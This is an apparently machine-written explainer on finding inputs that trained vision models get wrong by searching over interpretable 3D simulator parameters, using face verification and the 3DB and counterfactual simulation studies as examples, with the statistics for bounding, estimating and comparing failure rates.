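# Using Interpretable Simulator Parameters to Find Inputs That Trained Models Get Wrong

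## Fixed test sets, simulators and the search for failures

In simulator-based failure search, a tester takes a program that builds inputs from settings, such as the angle of a head or the brightness of a lamp, and looks for settings at which a trained machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. The more common test scores the model on labelled examples collected beforehand. Most research on failure search comes from computer vision, where the program is a 3D renderer like those used in games and film. Researchers in driving and robotics apply the same idea to scenes that unfold over time.

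A face-verification model, which takes two pictures and decides whether they show the same person, will serve as a running example. Typically the model turns each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes how nearly the two lists point in the same direction, a score called cosine similarity. If the score is above some cutoff, the model decides that the pictures show the same person. The system's owner sets the cutoff to implement a policy, as NIST, the US standards institute, notes in its slides on biometrics. The model can wrongly reject two pictures of one person (a false non-match) or wrongly accept pictures of two people as one (a false match).

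### What a fixed validation set measures

A fixed validation set is a collection of labelled inputs chosen before the test and kept the same for every model. The best-known one for face verification, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), contains 13,233 news photographs of 5,749 people, arranged into matched and mismatched pairs (Huang, Ramesh and colleagues, 2007). A method's final score is the mean percentage of pairs it gets right over ten rounds, each with a different tenth of the data held out. Because everyone uses the same pairs, two models' scores are comparable. Each score estimates how often the model is right on pairs like those in the collection.

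The phrase "like those in the collection" is a real restriction. Huang and colleagues say that few of their photographs were taken in extreme or very low light. They also kept only faces that an automatic detector found, which left few side views and few views from above or below. The project's web page, *Labeled Faces in the Wild Home*, says that poor lighting and extreme poses are not a major part of the set, and that its creators published it to help research, not to vet commercial products before deployment.

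LFW is not unusual in this respect. According to *M2FPA* (2019), face collections from the internet have a long-tailed distribution of poses, with many nearly frontal faces and few profiles, and accurate pose labels are expensive to obtain. In *Towards Large-Scale Pose-Invariant Face Recognition Using Face Defrontalization*, Mesec and Jović (2025) still find that most public sets contain mainly frontal faces, while Multi-PIE, a laboratory set, has many poses but few identities.

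Combinations of rare conditions are even rarer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of pairs include a profile view, 2% include a dimly lit face, and the two conditions are independent. Then 0.04% of pairs have both, or two pairs in a set of 5,000. A model that gets those two pairs wrong loses 0.04 percentage points of accuracy, which nobody reading the score would notice.

The kinds of image that are rare in a collection may also be the hardest to get right. *Pose-Robust Face Recognition via Deep Residual Equivariant Mapping* (2018) breaks down a baseline network's errors by the yaw (the left-right turn of the head) of each face. Most of the false non-matches occurred when one face was frontal and the other in profile.

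A fixed set can target a known weakness, but someone has to think of the weakness first and then find the photographs. NIST's current evaluation has a separate category for faces turned 45 degrees or more, and the trade publication Biometric Update reported in March 2026 that an algorithm from the company ROC ranked fourth on mugshots but fourteenth in this category. Testing profiles in dim light would need another collection, and testing profiles in dim light with an open mouth would need yet another. Six factors with ten levels each give a million combinations. In *Deep Nets*, Yuille and Liu (2018) ask the general question of how anyone can test a vision system for a combinatorial world on a finite amount of data.

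### How a simulator makes a labelled picture

A simulator is a program that turns a list of parameters into an input for the tested model. *Simulations for Validation of Vision Systems* (2015) describes a graphics engine as a parameterised system that takes geometry, appearance, illumination and sensor settings and produces an image or video. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) write the renderer as a function of five groups of settings: the object's mesh (a surface built of small triangles), its textures, the background, the camera and the lighting. The program rotates the object by multiplying every corner of every triangle by rotation matrices for yaw, pitch and roll, and moves it by adding the same offset to every corner. It then computes the colour of each pixel. The parameter space is the set of all permitted combinations of settings.

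*Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models* (Ruiz, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2021) uses a head model called FLAME, whose range of head shapes comes from 3,800 three-dimensional scans. Shape coefficients deform the head, texture coefficients colour the skin, and other settings control expression, pose, lights and camera. To make a test pair, the tester picks one set of shape and texture coefficients, which defines an invented person, and renders that head facing the camera. The tester then changes the yaw and renders again with the same coefficients, so both pictures show the same person.

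So the label needs no human annotator, which removes one source of error. LFW's makers named people by hand with the help of photo captions, and the project's web page lists several "matched" pairs that show two different people.

A true label is of little use, though, if nobody can tell what the image shows. If the lamp is turned down to zero, both renders come out black. The pair still shows one person, by construction, but a model that rejects it has done nothing wrong. Generated inputs must therefore be valid, meaning that they are plausible and still deserve the label that the simulator gives them. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) offer a workable test, by which an input is valid if a human expert can confidently give it a label from the task's domain. They distinguish validity from realism, since a digitally altered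 dog can look unreal and still be recognisable as an animal.

*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) has human assessors check separately whether an image belongs to the domain and whether it matches its intended label. Riccio and Tonella compared five test generators on three classification tasks. Automated checkers accepted 84% of the generated images as valid, but the images did not always keep their expected label, and the checkers matched human judgement only 78% of the time. Those generators start from inputs with known labels and assume that small changes do not alter the label. A 3D face simulator does not need that assumption for identity, but a person still has to inspect the images.

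### What makes a parameter interpretable

An interpretable parameter is a simulator setting whose meaning a person can state, such as head yaw. Yaw has a unit, people can predict the effect of raising it, and software can estimate it from an ordinary photograph, so an engineer who finds a failure at 70 degrees of yaw knows which real photographs to take. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* (2026) adds that such parameters can be independent, since controllable generators expose separate, named settings for lighting, viewpoint, material and occlusion, and a tester can change one while holding the others fixed.

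Many neural image generators turn a list of random numbers, the latent vector, into a picture. Unlike simulator parameters, the numbers in an unlabelled latent vector have no stated meaning. Sinvad, one of the tools in Riccio and Tonella's comparison, makes new test images by adding a random amount to a single number in that list. In a face generator, raising coordinate 37 might change the person's age, or both the age and the background, and an engineer can find out only by looking at the images. Even if a model does fail when coordinate 37 exceeds 1.9, that doesn't tell the engineer what to photograph.

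Many parameters are only partly interpretable. FLAME's shape coefficients come from a statistical summary of the scans and were not designed to match words. Ruiz and colleagues report that the first two roughly control the height and width of the face. The fourth tucks in the jaw, a change that is obvious in profile but barely visible from the front. People can roughly interpret these coefficients after rendering them and looking at the results.

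### Average risk and the worst case

Let $f$ be the tested model, $\rho$ a list of parameter values and $C$ the parameter space. The simulator draws an input $x$ and its label $y$ from a distribution $q(x,y\mid\rho)$, because some details, such as sensor noise, may stay random after the tester fixes $\rho$. The loss $L(f(x),y)$ grows as the model's output gets worse, and an output counts as wrong when its loss exceeds the failure threshold $T$. For a same-person pair with cosine similarity $s$, one simple choice is $L = 1 - s$. One network in Ruiz and colleagues' study has a similarity cutoff of 0.298, which gives $T = 0.702$ with this loss.

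The average risk is the expected loss when the parameters come from some distribution $b$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho\sim b}\big[\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q(x,y\mid\rho)}[L(f(x),y)]\,\big]$$

The worst-case problem asks for the parameters that maximise the expected loss, and the worst-case risk is the value they reach:

$$\max_{\rho\in C}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q(x,y\mid\rho)}[L(f(x),y)]$$

The average and worst-case risks can differ greatly for the same model. Suppose the loss is 0.80 on dim profiles and 0.30 on all others, and $b$ produces a dim profile once in a thousand draws. The average risk is then 0.3005, well below the threshold, but the worst-case risk is 0.80, well above it.

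The average risk and the worst case also respond to different choices. If the tester makes dim profiles more common in $b$, the average risk rises but the worst case does not change. If the tester instead widens $C$ to allow darker rooms, the worst case can rise but cannot fall. The average risk therefore indicates how the model will perform in deployment only to the extent that $b$ resembles the conditions there and the simulated pictures resemble real ones. The worst case does not show how often it occurs. Yuille and Liu prefer the worst case where failures have major consequences, as in self-driving cars or cancer diagnosis. They compare this to how engineers test aircraft, by looking systematically for weak points.

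In practice, hardly anyone solves the worst-case problem. The loss is usually a bumpy function of many parameters, and proving that one setting is the worst would mean ruling out all the others. Most researchers instead look for any $\rho$ whose expected loss exceeds $T$, as Ruiz and colleagues do explicitly. That is often enough for debugging, though a search that stops at the first failure may well find a mild one.

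### How this differs from pixel-level adversarial examples

Researchers were optimising inputs to fool models before they used simulators. A classical adversarial example is made by adding a small perturbation to an existing image and adjusting its pixel values until the model errs. A limit on the perturbation's size, the "norm-ball" in the title of *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (2018), keeps the image looking the same to a person, so the original label still applies.

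With a simulator, the optimisation adjusts the scene before it is rendered, rather than the pixels of the finished image. A colour face image of 112 by 112 pixels, the size Mesec and Jović work with, contains 37,632 numbers that a pixel attack could adjust. Ruiz and colleagues' larger search adjusts only 62: 30 for shape, 30 for texture, and two for the yaw and pitch of the head. Turning a head by 60 degrees changes many pixels by far more than an imperceptible perturbation would, but the result is still a picture that a photographer could take.

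This affects what a failure is useful for. Riccio and Tonella argue that pixel-perturbed images rarely resemble anything a working camera records, so they matter more for security testing than for checking how a system performs in normal use. Alcorn and colleagues open with a failure in normal use that no attacker caused, a fatal crash in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky.

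The two approaches overlap somewhat. *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* keeps the bounded perturbation but applies the bound to physical scene parameters. In both approaches, the tester has to make sure the inputs are plausible. A pixel attack does this by limiting the perturbation, while a simulator search relies on the quality of the simulator and the ranges it may explore.

### The five parts of a test

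Every test of this kind has the same five parts, and people make consequential choices in each.

1. The simulator. Its makers decide which parameters exist, and without a setting for glasses no search will ever find a failure that glasses cause. Ruiz and colleagues warn that a face simulator with too little variety can miss a bias in the tested model. Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 3D objects and kept the 30 best after checking the renders against real photographs.

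2. The permitted ranges. Ruiz and colleagues allow yaw up to 90 degrees either way, pitch up to 22.5 degrees, and each shape or texture coefficient up to two standard deviations from average. Limits on single coefficients do not stop a search from combining thirty near-extreme values into a head that hardly anyone has. Alcorn and colleagues let objects rotate freely and required only that the object's centre stay in the frame, so an upside-down school bus counts as a fair question.

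3. The tested model. Its weights stay fixed during the test, but the tester decides how much of the surrounding system to include. Mesec and Jović describe a pipeline that detects the face, aligns it and only then computes the embedding, and they note that alignment often goes wrong on profiles because the software misplaces facial landmarks. Feeding renders straight to the last stage tests something other than the product.

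4. The oracle, which is the rule that decides whether an output counts as a failure. Raising the similarity cutoff turns more same-person pairs into failures without any change to the model. The choice of pairs matters too. Ruiz and colleagues render only pairs of the same person, so their search can find false non-matches and no false matches. *Pose-Robust Face Recognition via Deep Residual Equivariant Mapping* found false matches concentrated where both faces were at extreme angles, and a search over same-person pairs would miss all of those.

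5. The search rule. It may draw parameters at random, step through a grid, or use earlier results to pick the next setting. The tester also chooses the score that guides it, the point at which it stops, and the search budget, meaning the number of simulated inputs it may generate and test. Ruiz and colleagues cap each run at 200 iterations. A run that reaches such a cap without a failure leaves open whether the model has no weakness in that space or the search was looking in the wrong corner of it.

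## What a search and a random test set can each establish

A random test that finds no failure also leaves open whether the model has a weakness, but the tester can put a number on the remaining doubt. Suppose the model fails on 0.1% of the inputs that the sampling distribution produces. Each draw then misses the failures with probability 0.999, and 1,000 independent draws all miss them with probability

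$$0.999^{1000}\approx 0.37.$$

A model that fails on one in a thousand inputs has more than a one-in-three chance of making no errors on a test set of 1,000 random inputs. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 inputs.

### How much a clean random test rules out

The same calculation run backwards gives an upper bound on the failure rate. After $n$ draws without a failure, the tester solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ to find the failure rate $p$ at which that result would have a 5% chance. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and $\ln 0.05$ is close to $-3$, so $p \approx 3/n$. A thousand draws without a failure therefore put the failure rate below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it, for $n$ above 30, to surgeons reporting series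 of operations without a death.

A less specialised inequality can give a much looser bound from the same data. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) applies Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on averages, to a test with no failures. For 1,000 random draws, the upper bound is about 4.3%, some fourteen times that given by the rule of three, because Hoeffding's inequality ignores how little the count varies when failures are rare.

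Estimating a small failure rate precisely takes far more samples than bounding it. For a failure probability near $10^{-r}$, an estimate with a 10% error takes about $10^{r+2}$ draws, according to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026). For a failure rate of 0.1%, that is 100,000 renders. Ruiz and colleagues drew 1,000 settings uniformly for one of their face networks and found one failure. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 1 in 40,000 to about 1 in 180.

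### What a directed search adds

Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks that testers sometimes confuse. Falsification means finding any failure, most-likely failure analysis means finding the failure that is most probable under the assumed distribution, and failure probability estimation means estimating how often failures happen. A directed search is good at falsification, which requires only one valid failure, however many other inputs the model gets right.

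The search's success rate is a poor estimate of how often failures happen, because the search picks inputs that seem likely to fail. Ruiz and colleagues report 99% accuracy for a network on 100 random identities and 36% "accuracy" for the same network over 100 search runs, where "accuracy" is the share of runs that ended without fooling the network. This does not mean that the network has a 64% chance of rejecting a customer's face. The 36% figure depends on the search's settings and its cap of 200 iterations, and letting the unsuccessful runs continue could lower it but not raise it.

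### When a search finds nothing

The rule of three doesn't apply to a search that finds no failures, because the search's samples depend on one another and don't come from a fixed distribution. The result is informative only if the tester knows how good the search is at finding failures, or how much of the space it covered.

One way to measure a search's power is to plant weaknesses in a model and count how many it finds. If it finds 18 of 20, then finding none in the real model is decent evidence against weaknesses of that size and kind, provided the planted ones were hard to find. *Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner* (Shu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) trained an object classifier only on views from within 30 degrees of the horizontal, and its search found failures from above and below. But the excluded views made up two thirds of the permitted elevation range, so random sampling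 would often have landed there too. The experiment is therefore a useful check that the search concentrates on a weakness, but only weak evidence that it could find a rare one.

Coverage measures how well the tested points fill the parameter space. A version that Corso and colleagues describe lays a grid of $n$ points with spacing $\delta$ over the space, takes the distance $d_j$ from each grid point to the nearest test, and computes

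$$C = 1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\min(d_j,\delta)}{\delta}.$$

If yaw is the only parameter, ranging from 0 to 90 degrees, and the tests are at 0, 10 and 60, then a grid with 30-degree spacing has distances of 0, 20, 0 and 30 degrees from its points to the nearest test, and coverage is 0.58. With 10-degree spacing, coverage for the same three tests is 0.30. A coverage figure therefore means little unless the grid is reported with it. Another measure, star discrepancy, is the largest difference between a region's share of the tests and its share of the volume.

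Neither measure helps much in a large space. Ruiz and colleagues' larger search has 62 parameters. Splitting each one into a low half and a high half gives more than four quintillion boxes, and no search will visit a noticeable fraction of them.

### Getting a rate from a directed search

A tester who wants both the efficiency of a search and a failure rate can use importance sampling, which draws suspicious inputs too often and then corrects for having done so. Let $b(\rho)$ be the target density, meaning how often each parameter setting should count, and let $g(\rho)$ be the search density, meaning how often the tester actually draws it. Let $F(\rho)$ be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by $g$ changes nothing:

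$$P_{\text{fail}}=\int F(\rho)\,b(\rho)\,d\rho=\int F(\rho)\,\frac{b(\rho)}{g(\rho)}\,g(\rho)\,d\rho.$$

The right-hand side is an average over draws from $g$, so the tester can estimate it from $N$ such draws:

$$\hat P_{\text{fail}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(\rho_i)\,F(\rho_i),\qquad w(\rho)=\frac{b(\rho)}{g(\rho)}.$$

Suppose dim profiles make up 1% of the target distribution, and the model fails on 10% of them and on nothing else. The true failure rate is then 0.1%. The tester suspects that the model fails on dim profiles, so they draw 500 of their 1,000 test inputs from that group.

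| | Dim profiles | All other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Share under the target density | 1% | 99% |
| Share under the search density | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of each failure | 0.02 | 1.98 |
| Draws | 500 | 500 |
| Failures (expected) | 50 | 0 |

The raw failure rate is 50 in 1,000 draws, or 5%, which is fifty times too high. Weighting each failure by 0.02 gives the correct rate, 50 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 0.1%. The standard error is about 14% of this estimate, and plain sampling would need roughly 53,000 draws to match that precision.

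A single heavily weighted failure can change the corrected estimate a lot. If just one of the 500 other pairs had failed, it would have added 1.98 / 1,000 and tripled the estimate. Corso and colleagues treat large weights as a sign of a badly chosen search density. Leaving the other pairs out would be worse, because the tester would never see that failure and the results would give no sign of it. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states that the search density must cover the whole failure region. The ideal density would draw only failures, in proportion to $b$, and would give an exact answer every time, but writing it down requires knowing the failure probability that the tester is trying to find.

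In practice, testers approximate the ideal search density. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) uses a surrogate, a statistical model that approximates the simulator with much less computation, to guide the choice of density. A search that doesn't record how probable each draw was, as is typical of genetic algorithms, can suggest where to sample, but testers cannot afterwards reweight the failures it finds.

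### Guarantees for weighted samples

An estimate of 0.1% is not yet a guarantee that the rate is low. Weighted results take values other than 0 and 1, so the usual binomial bounds, including the rule of three, no longer apply. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive a replacement. They first explore the space with a surrogate to find a failure-prone region. They then draw fresh samples from a mixture, taking a share $\alpha$ from that region and the rest from the target distribution. Because the target always supplies at least $1-\alpha$ of the mixture density, no weight can exceed $W_{\max}=1/(1-\alpha)$. With confidence $1-\beta$,

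$$P_{\text{fail}}\le \bar Z+\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}}+\frac{7\,W_{\max}\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)},$$

where $\bar Z$ is the weighted estimate and $\hat V$ is the sample variance of the weighted results.

The dim-profile example already has this form, with a largest weight of 1.98. At 95% confidence, the three terms are 0.10%, 0.04% and 1.71%, which give an upper bound of about 1.8%. Plain sampling with one failure in 1,000 draws would give an upper bound of about 0.5%. The weighted estimate is much more precise here, but its upper bound is looser. The last term shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, so the method becomes worthwhile with larger budgets.

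Dietrich and colleagues' results fit that pattern. For a simulated drone with 12 state variables, their method gave an upper bound of 0.0138 on the failure rate after a million samples, compared with 0.0143 from plain sampling. The reference value, estimated from 100 million plain draws, was 0.0137. A modest gain is expected here, because the surrogate had missed some of the failures and only 15% of the draws came from its region. On a simpler car-braking problem, their bound approached the true rate much faster than the plain-sampling bound did. Neither system included an image model, and rendering a million images to test one would take a lot of computation.

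### Splitting

Splitting reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. For the face model, the tester might set similarity levels between a typical score and the rejection cutoff.

1. Draw 1,000 settings from the target distribution and keep the 100 with the lowest similarity. The highest score among them becomes the first level.
2. Copy those 100 settings and make small random changes, accepting them by a rule that keeps the samples faithful to the target distribution below the first level. Continue until there are 1,000 again.
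3. Keep the lowest 100 of these, set the next level, and repeat until the level reaches the cutoff.
4. Multiply the fractions that got through.

If a tenth of the samples pass each of three stages, the estimated failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, from about 3,000 renders. Related samples carry less information than independent ones, so the saving over plain sampling is smaller than it looks. The method also needs a score that falls gradually as inputs get closer to failure, and it can easily miss a small, isolated group of failures.

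*Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities* (Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues) analyses splitting for simulations that unfold over time. The version for fixed lists of parameters is usually called subset simulation. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of driving-system testing in industry, recommends it for rare traffic situations, though the practitioners consulted said that spaces with many parameters are a key limitation. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines subset simulation with adaptive importance sampling.

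### The rate belongs to the assumed distribution

All these methods estimate the failure rate under $b$, which somebody has to choose, and the choice can change the estimate considerably. Ruiz and colleagues tested one network on random samples from the same simulator, and it failed on 0.2% of pairs when they drew the parameters uniformly and on 2.3% when they used a wide bell curve.

Both figures are average risks, so they carry over to an airport gate only if $b$ and the renders resemble what the cameras there record. A narrow confidence interval is not evidence of that resemblance, because it reflects only the number of draws and would be just as narrow if the assumed distribution were wrong.

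### Comparing two models

A search selects inputs based on the model's earlier outputs, whereas a fixed test set is the same for every model. Shu and colleagues liken the search to an interview and the fixed set to a standardised test. Search results, like interview scores, are harder to compare across models.

Running a search for more steps on one model than on another can reverse their ranking. Shu and colleagues' reinforcement-learning search cut the average probability that AlexNet, an older image classifier, gave to the correct class to 18.9% after 300 steps, and cut it to 13.1% after 500 steps for the newer ResNet34. ResNet34 did better in every comparison at the same number of steps, so AlexNet's higher figure here reflects its shorter search.

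Testers should also measure the search and random testing budgets in the same unit. Ruiz and colleagues found 51 failures in 12,587 search iterations and one failure in 1,000 random iterations, and conclude that the search was about four times as efficient. But their algorithm can test several settings per iteration, and the random failure rate is estimated from a single failure. Given the confidence interval for that rate, the true ratio could be over a hundred or slightly below one.

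Search results also depend on luck, so a fair comparison of search methods or of models needs repeated runs. *TESTNAV* (2026) compares search methods over ten random seeds, plots how much of a reference set each has recovered at each budget, and shows the spread between runs. In one setting, the area under that curve was 0.704 for its own method, 0.510 for random search and 0.557 for a greedy search.

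The tester can then run each model on the failures found against the other. In a hypothetical example, searches against models A and B find 40 failures each. B fails on 30 of the 40 found against A, while A fails on only 5 of the 40 found against B. This is fairly good evidence that A handles B's weak spots better than B handles A's. The comparison leaves out each model's results on its own list, since it fails on all of those inputs by construction. The two figures cover only the parts of the space that the searches happened to reach, so they are not overall failure rates.

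For ranking models, a shared fixed test set is simpler than a search and usually better. It is easy to reuse, other people can check the score, and nobody can tune a search to favour a particular model. The usual objection is that models can learn the set. In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, Sorokin and Friedl (2026) say that public datasets are probably already in the training data of vision-language models, which take an image and answer in text, but they do not measure this. Developers can also overfit a set without training on it, by keeping whichever version of a model scores best.

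A simulator allows a compromise in which the tester draws one random set from the agreed distribution, gives it to every model, and draws a new set for the next round. Developers cannot memorise the new images in advance, although they could still tune a model to the look of the renderer. A fixed test set built from the failures a search found is less fair unless the search targeted all the models equally, because models it did not target have an advantage.

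### Counting distinct failures

A search that finds a failure at 70 degrees of yaw will probably find another at 70.1. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019) reports that inputs that cause failures in conventional software often cluster into contiguous regions, and Ruiz and colleagues report connected failure regions in simulated faces. A hundred failures may therefore all come from one region and amount to a single discovery. Sorokin and Friedl, who test models on rendered car interiors, give the example of failing scenes that differ only by a slight turn of a piece of luggage. Their search produced up to 10 times the failure rate of random scene generation, but only up to 3.6 times the coverage. The two maxima may come from different experiments, but the gap is a reason not to rely on the failure rate alone.

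To count distinct failures, a tester can pool the failures from all the searches and group similar ones into clusters. Cluster coverage is the share of clusters in which a given search found at least one failure. Entropy adds how evenly the failures are spread. If a fraction $p_i$ of a search's failures falls in cluster $i$,

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i.$$

Here are two invented searches, with ten clusters in the pool:

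| | Failures | Failures per cluster reached | Cluster coverage | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive search | 100 | 97, 1, 1, 1 | 40% | 0.24 bits |
| Varied search | 20 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 40% | 2 bits |

Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of clusters, which is about 1.2 for the repetitive search and 4 for the varied one, even though the repetitive search found five times as many failures. Coverage and entropy are best reported together, because a search that finds only one failure in each of two clusters has perfectly even results but has found very little.

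A simpler score divides the number of clusters by the number of tests. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) uses this score. Because the score tends towards zero as the sample grows, the paper compares it with the score of a uniformly random sample of the same size.

All these figures depend on how the tester measures similarity. The tester has to decide how many degrees of yaw equal one step of lamp brightness, and should do so before seeing which search performs better. Clustering can also separate failures that share a cause. Thirty differently shaped heads that fail at 80 degrees of yaw may land in thirty clusters, even though the profile view causes every failure. To check whether the profile view is the cause, the tester can turn one of those heads back towards the camera, keep every other setting the same, and see whether the failure goes away.

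## Changing scene parameters one at a time

Turning one of those heads back towards the camera is a controlled experiment. Because nothing else changes between the two renders, any difference in the model's scores comes from the change in yaw. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) describes a strict version in which even the random-noise seeds stay the same across variants.

Photographs rarely show the effect of changing only one thing. An elephant photographed on a road and another photographed in a museum differ in much more than their backgrounds. *PUG* (Bordes et al., 2023) renders the same 3D animals against 64 backgrounds, so if a classifier recognises the elephant on the road but not in the museum, researchers can attribute the error to the change of background.

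A sweep repeats the comparison across a parameter's range. A yaw sweep, for example, produces a curve that shows where similarity drops below the cutoff. With six parameters at ten levels each, sweeping them one at a time from a reference setting takes 55 renders, whereas trying every combination takes a million.

### Why single-parameter sweeps miss interactions

Here are invented similarity scores for four same-person pairs. The cutoff is 0.30.

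| | Bright light | Dim light |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Profile | 0.55 | 0.20 |

A tester who starts from the bright frontal pair and changes one thing at a time visits three of the four cells, and the model accepts the pair in all three. Turning the head costs 0.25 and dimming the light costs 0.10. If the costs simply added up, the dim profile would score 0.45 and pass. It actually scores 0.20, and the shortfall is the interaction:

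$$0.20-0.55-0.70+0.80=-0.25.$$

A combination of changes can also fail when the changes don't interact. If each change lowered the score by 0.30 and the reductions added up, the dim profile would again score 0.20, although either change alone would leave the score at 0.50. A tester could predict that failure from the single sweeps if they had recorded the scores, not just passes and failures.

A factorial design tests every combination of the chosen levels, so it reveals interactions, but the number of renders grows quickly. One compromise is to change at most two parameters at a time, which takes 1,270 renders in the six-parameter example. Another is a fractional factorial design, which tests a carefully chosen subset of the combinations. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) recommends fractional designs for testing vision models.

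Rendering fewer combinations can make a parameter with no effect appear to have one. Suppose the tester adds a third parameter, an open or closed mouth, that has no effect, and renders only four of the eight combinations. The mouth is open in the bright frontal and dim profile pairs and closed in the other two. The open-mouth pairs average 0.50 and the closed-mouth pairs 0.625, so opening the mouth seems to lower the average by 0.125. This difference comes entirely from the interaction between yaw and light. Sarkar describes an eight-render plan for five two-level parameters as keeping their main effects unconfounded. That holds only if the interactions are negligible, because eight renders are too few to separate all five effects from the pairwise interactions.

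Sarkar applies analysis of variance to the results, computing $F$, the ratio of the variation in loss between a parameter's levels to the variation within them. In a test on a toy shape classifier with two planted weaknesses, both were significant. Object size was also significant, although Sarkar had planted no weakness there, and its $F$ of 5.8 was higher than the 2.1 for one of the planted weaknesses. The analysis covers each parameter separately, and Sarkar acknowledges that strong interactions between parameters would need a larger design.

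### A worked case: 3DB

*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman et al., 2021) is a general tool for these experiments. The user supplies 3D objects and environments and chooses "controls", such as rotation, zoom or background. A search policy, which can be a simple grid, determines which combinations to render. The program logs the model's answer for each image with the settings used to render it. In a dashboard that displays the log, the user can choose two controls as the axes of a heat map, fix others with sliders and average over the rest.

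The case studies all test ResNet-18, a small classifier that scores 69.8% on the validation photographs of ImageNet, the standard object-recognition dataset. ResNet-18 no longer represents the state of the art, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the procedure also applies to newer models.

Leclerc and colleagues first checked whether the network could recognise their 3D objects, from 16 ImageNet classes, in an easy pose on a plain white background. It recognised the baseball and the lemon every time, but the bowl only 17.5% of the time and the mug 13.4%. On ImageNet photographs, the same network recognised 84% of bowls and 42% of mugs. For the bowl, at least, the 3D object or its rendering is a more likely cause of the low score than the network. The mug's low score matters more, because two of the main case studies rely on the mug.

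In one experiment, Leclerc and colleagues rendered the mug in 408 environments. Accuracy was highest in those tagged as skies, fields and mountains, and lowest indoors and in cities. This is odd if the network uses surroundings as a clue, since mugs are usually indoors. The researchers suggest that clutter explains the result. They measured how many edges each background contained, and the network did worse on backgrounds with more edges.

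Clutter may well matter, but the lighting also changed with each background, because 3DB lights the object with the background image. A tester could separate the two effects by keeping the lighting fixed and replacing only what is behind the mug. Clutter also can't explain the 13.4% on plain white.

One real example of an interaction involved an orange. At double zoom, the network was generally very accurate, but it failed against one well-lit mountain background. A zoom sweep against almost any other background would have missed this failure.

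Leclerc and colleagues also replaced the objects' textures with seven animal skins, such as crocodile and zebra. To deal with the baseline problem, this time they counted only images that the network had classified correctly with the original texture. Accuracy on those images fell by 90 to 95% with every skin. The predictions matched the skin more often than the shape, although the network most often mistook the pitcher for a vase. A person would still call a zebra-striped teapot a teapot, so these failures count as real errors even if such scenes are rare.

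### From a weak spot to a new experiment

3DB can record which part of an object's surface appears at each pixel. Leclerc and colleagues used this to colour each part of an object by the network's accuracy when that part was in view. For the mug, accuracy was lower when the inside was visible.

They then noticed that the mugs in the ImageNet photographs usually had coffee in them, and hypothesised that the network was relying partly on the coffee to recognise the mug. To test this, they wrote a new control that filled the mug with a chosen mixture of water, milk and coffee. They restricted the camera to viewpoints that showed the inside of the mug and stepped through a grid of mixtures.

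The network's prediction was the same for all liquids at only 20.7% of the viewpoints. It was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug contained coffee. Adding water shifted its predictions towards "bucket", and milk shifted them towards "cup" or "pill bottle". One author went from the hypothesis to these results in less than a day.

This is good evidence that the liquid affects the prediction, because nothing else changed at each viewpoint. It is weaker evidence about failures, because the 20.7% instability figure includes every change of label, even from one wrong answer to another, and this network was usually wrong about the mug on a plain background. The training photographs are also only a suspected cause. Testing that would require retraining the network on photographs of empty mugs and repeating the test.

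### Comparing models with different baselines

Baselines matter even more when a tester compares two networks, because one may simply cope better with rendered images. Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing*, deal with this by scoring each network only on scenes that it gets right under an easy reference condition $\theta_0$. For a changed condition $\theta$, the score is

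$$C(\theta)=\frac{\text{number correct at both }\theta_0\text{ and }\theta}{\text{number correct at }\theta_0}.$$

If a network recognises 80 objects from the reference angle and 60 of those 80 from directly above, it scores 0.75 for the overhead view.

Their dataset has 272,000 images of 92 objects in a kitchen under 27 lighting environments. In five separate sweeps, they turned the object, moved the camera around it, raised the camera, shrank the object, and slid another object in front of it. They left out two classes that every network recognised poorly, a precaution that would probably have excluded the 3DB mug.

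The study compared ConvNext, a convolutional network (ConvNet), with Swin, a transformer, in five pairs of matched size. ConvNets and transformers were the two main families of image classifier at the time. On average, ConvNext kept more of its correct answers as the viewpoint changed. It also did clearly better on small objects in three of the five pairs. Swin did better when the other object was directly in front. The best network, a large ConvNext, kept about 73% of its correct answers in the overhead view.

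The sweep that moved the camera around the object also unintentionally changed how the light fell, because many scenes had a window behind the object. The sweep that turned the object in front of a fixed camera avoided this problem, and ConvNext's lead was smaller in that sweep. Ruiz and colleagues infer that part of its larger lead in the camera sweep came from handling light better.

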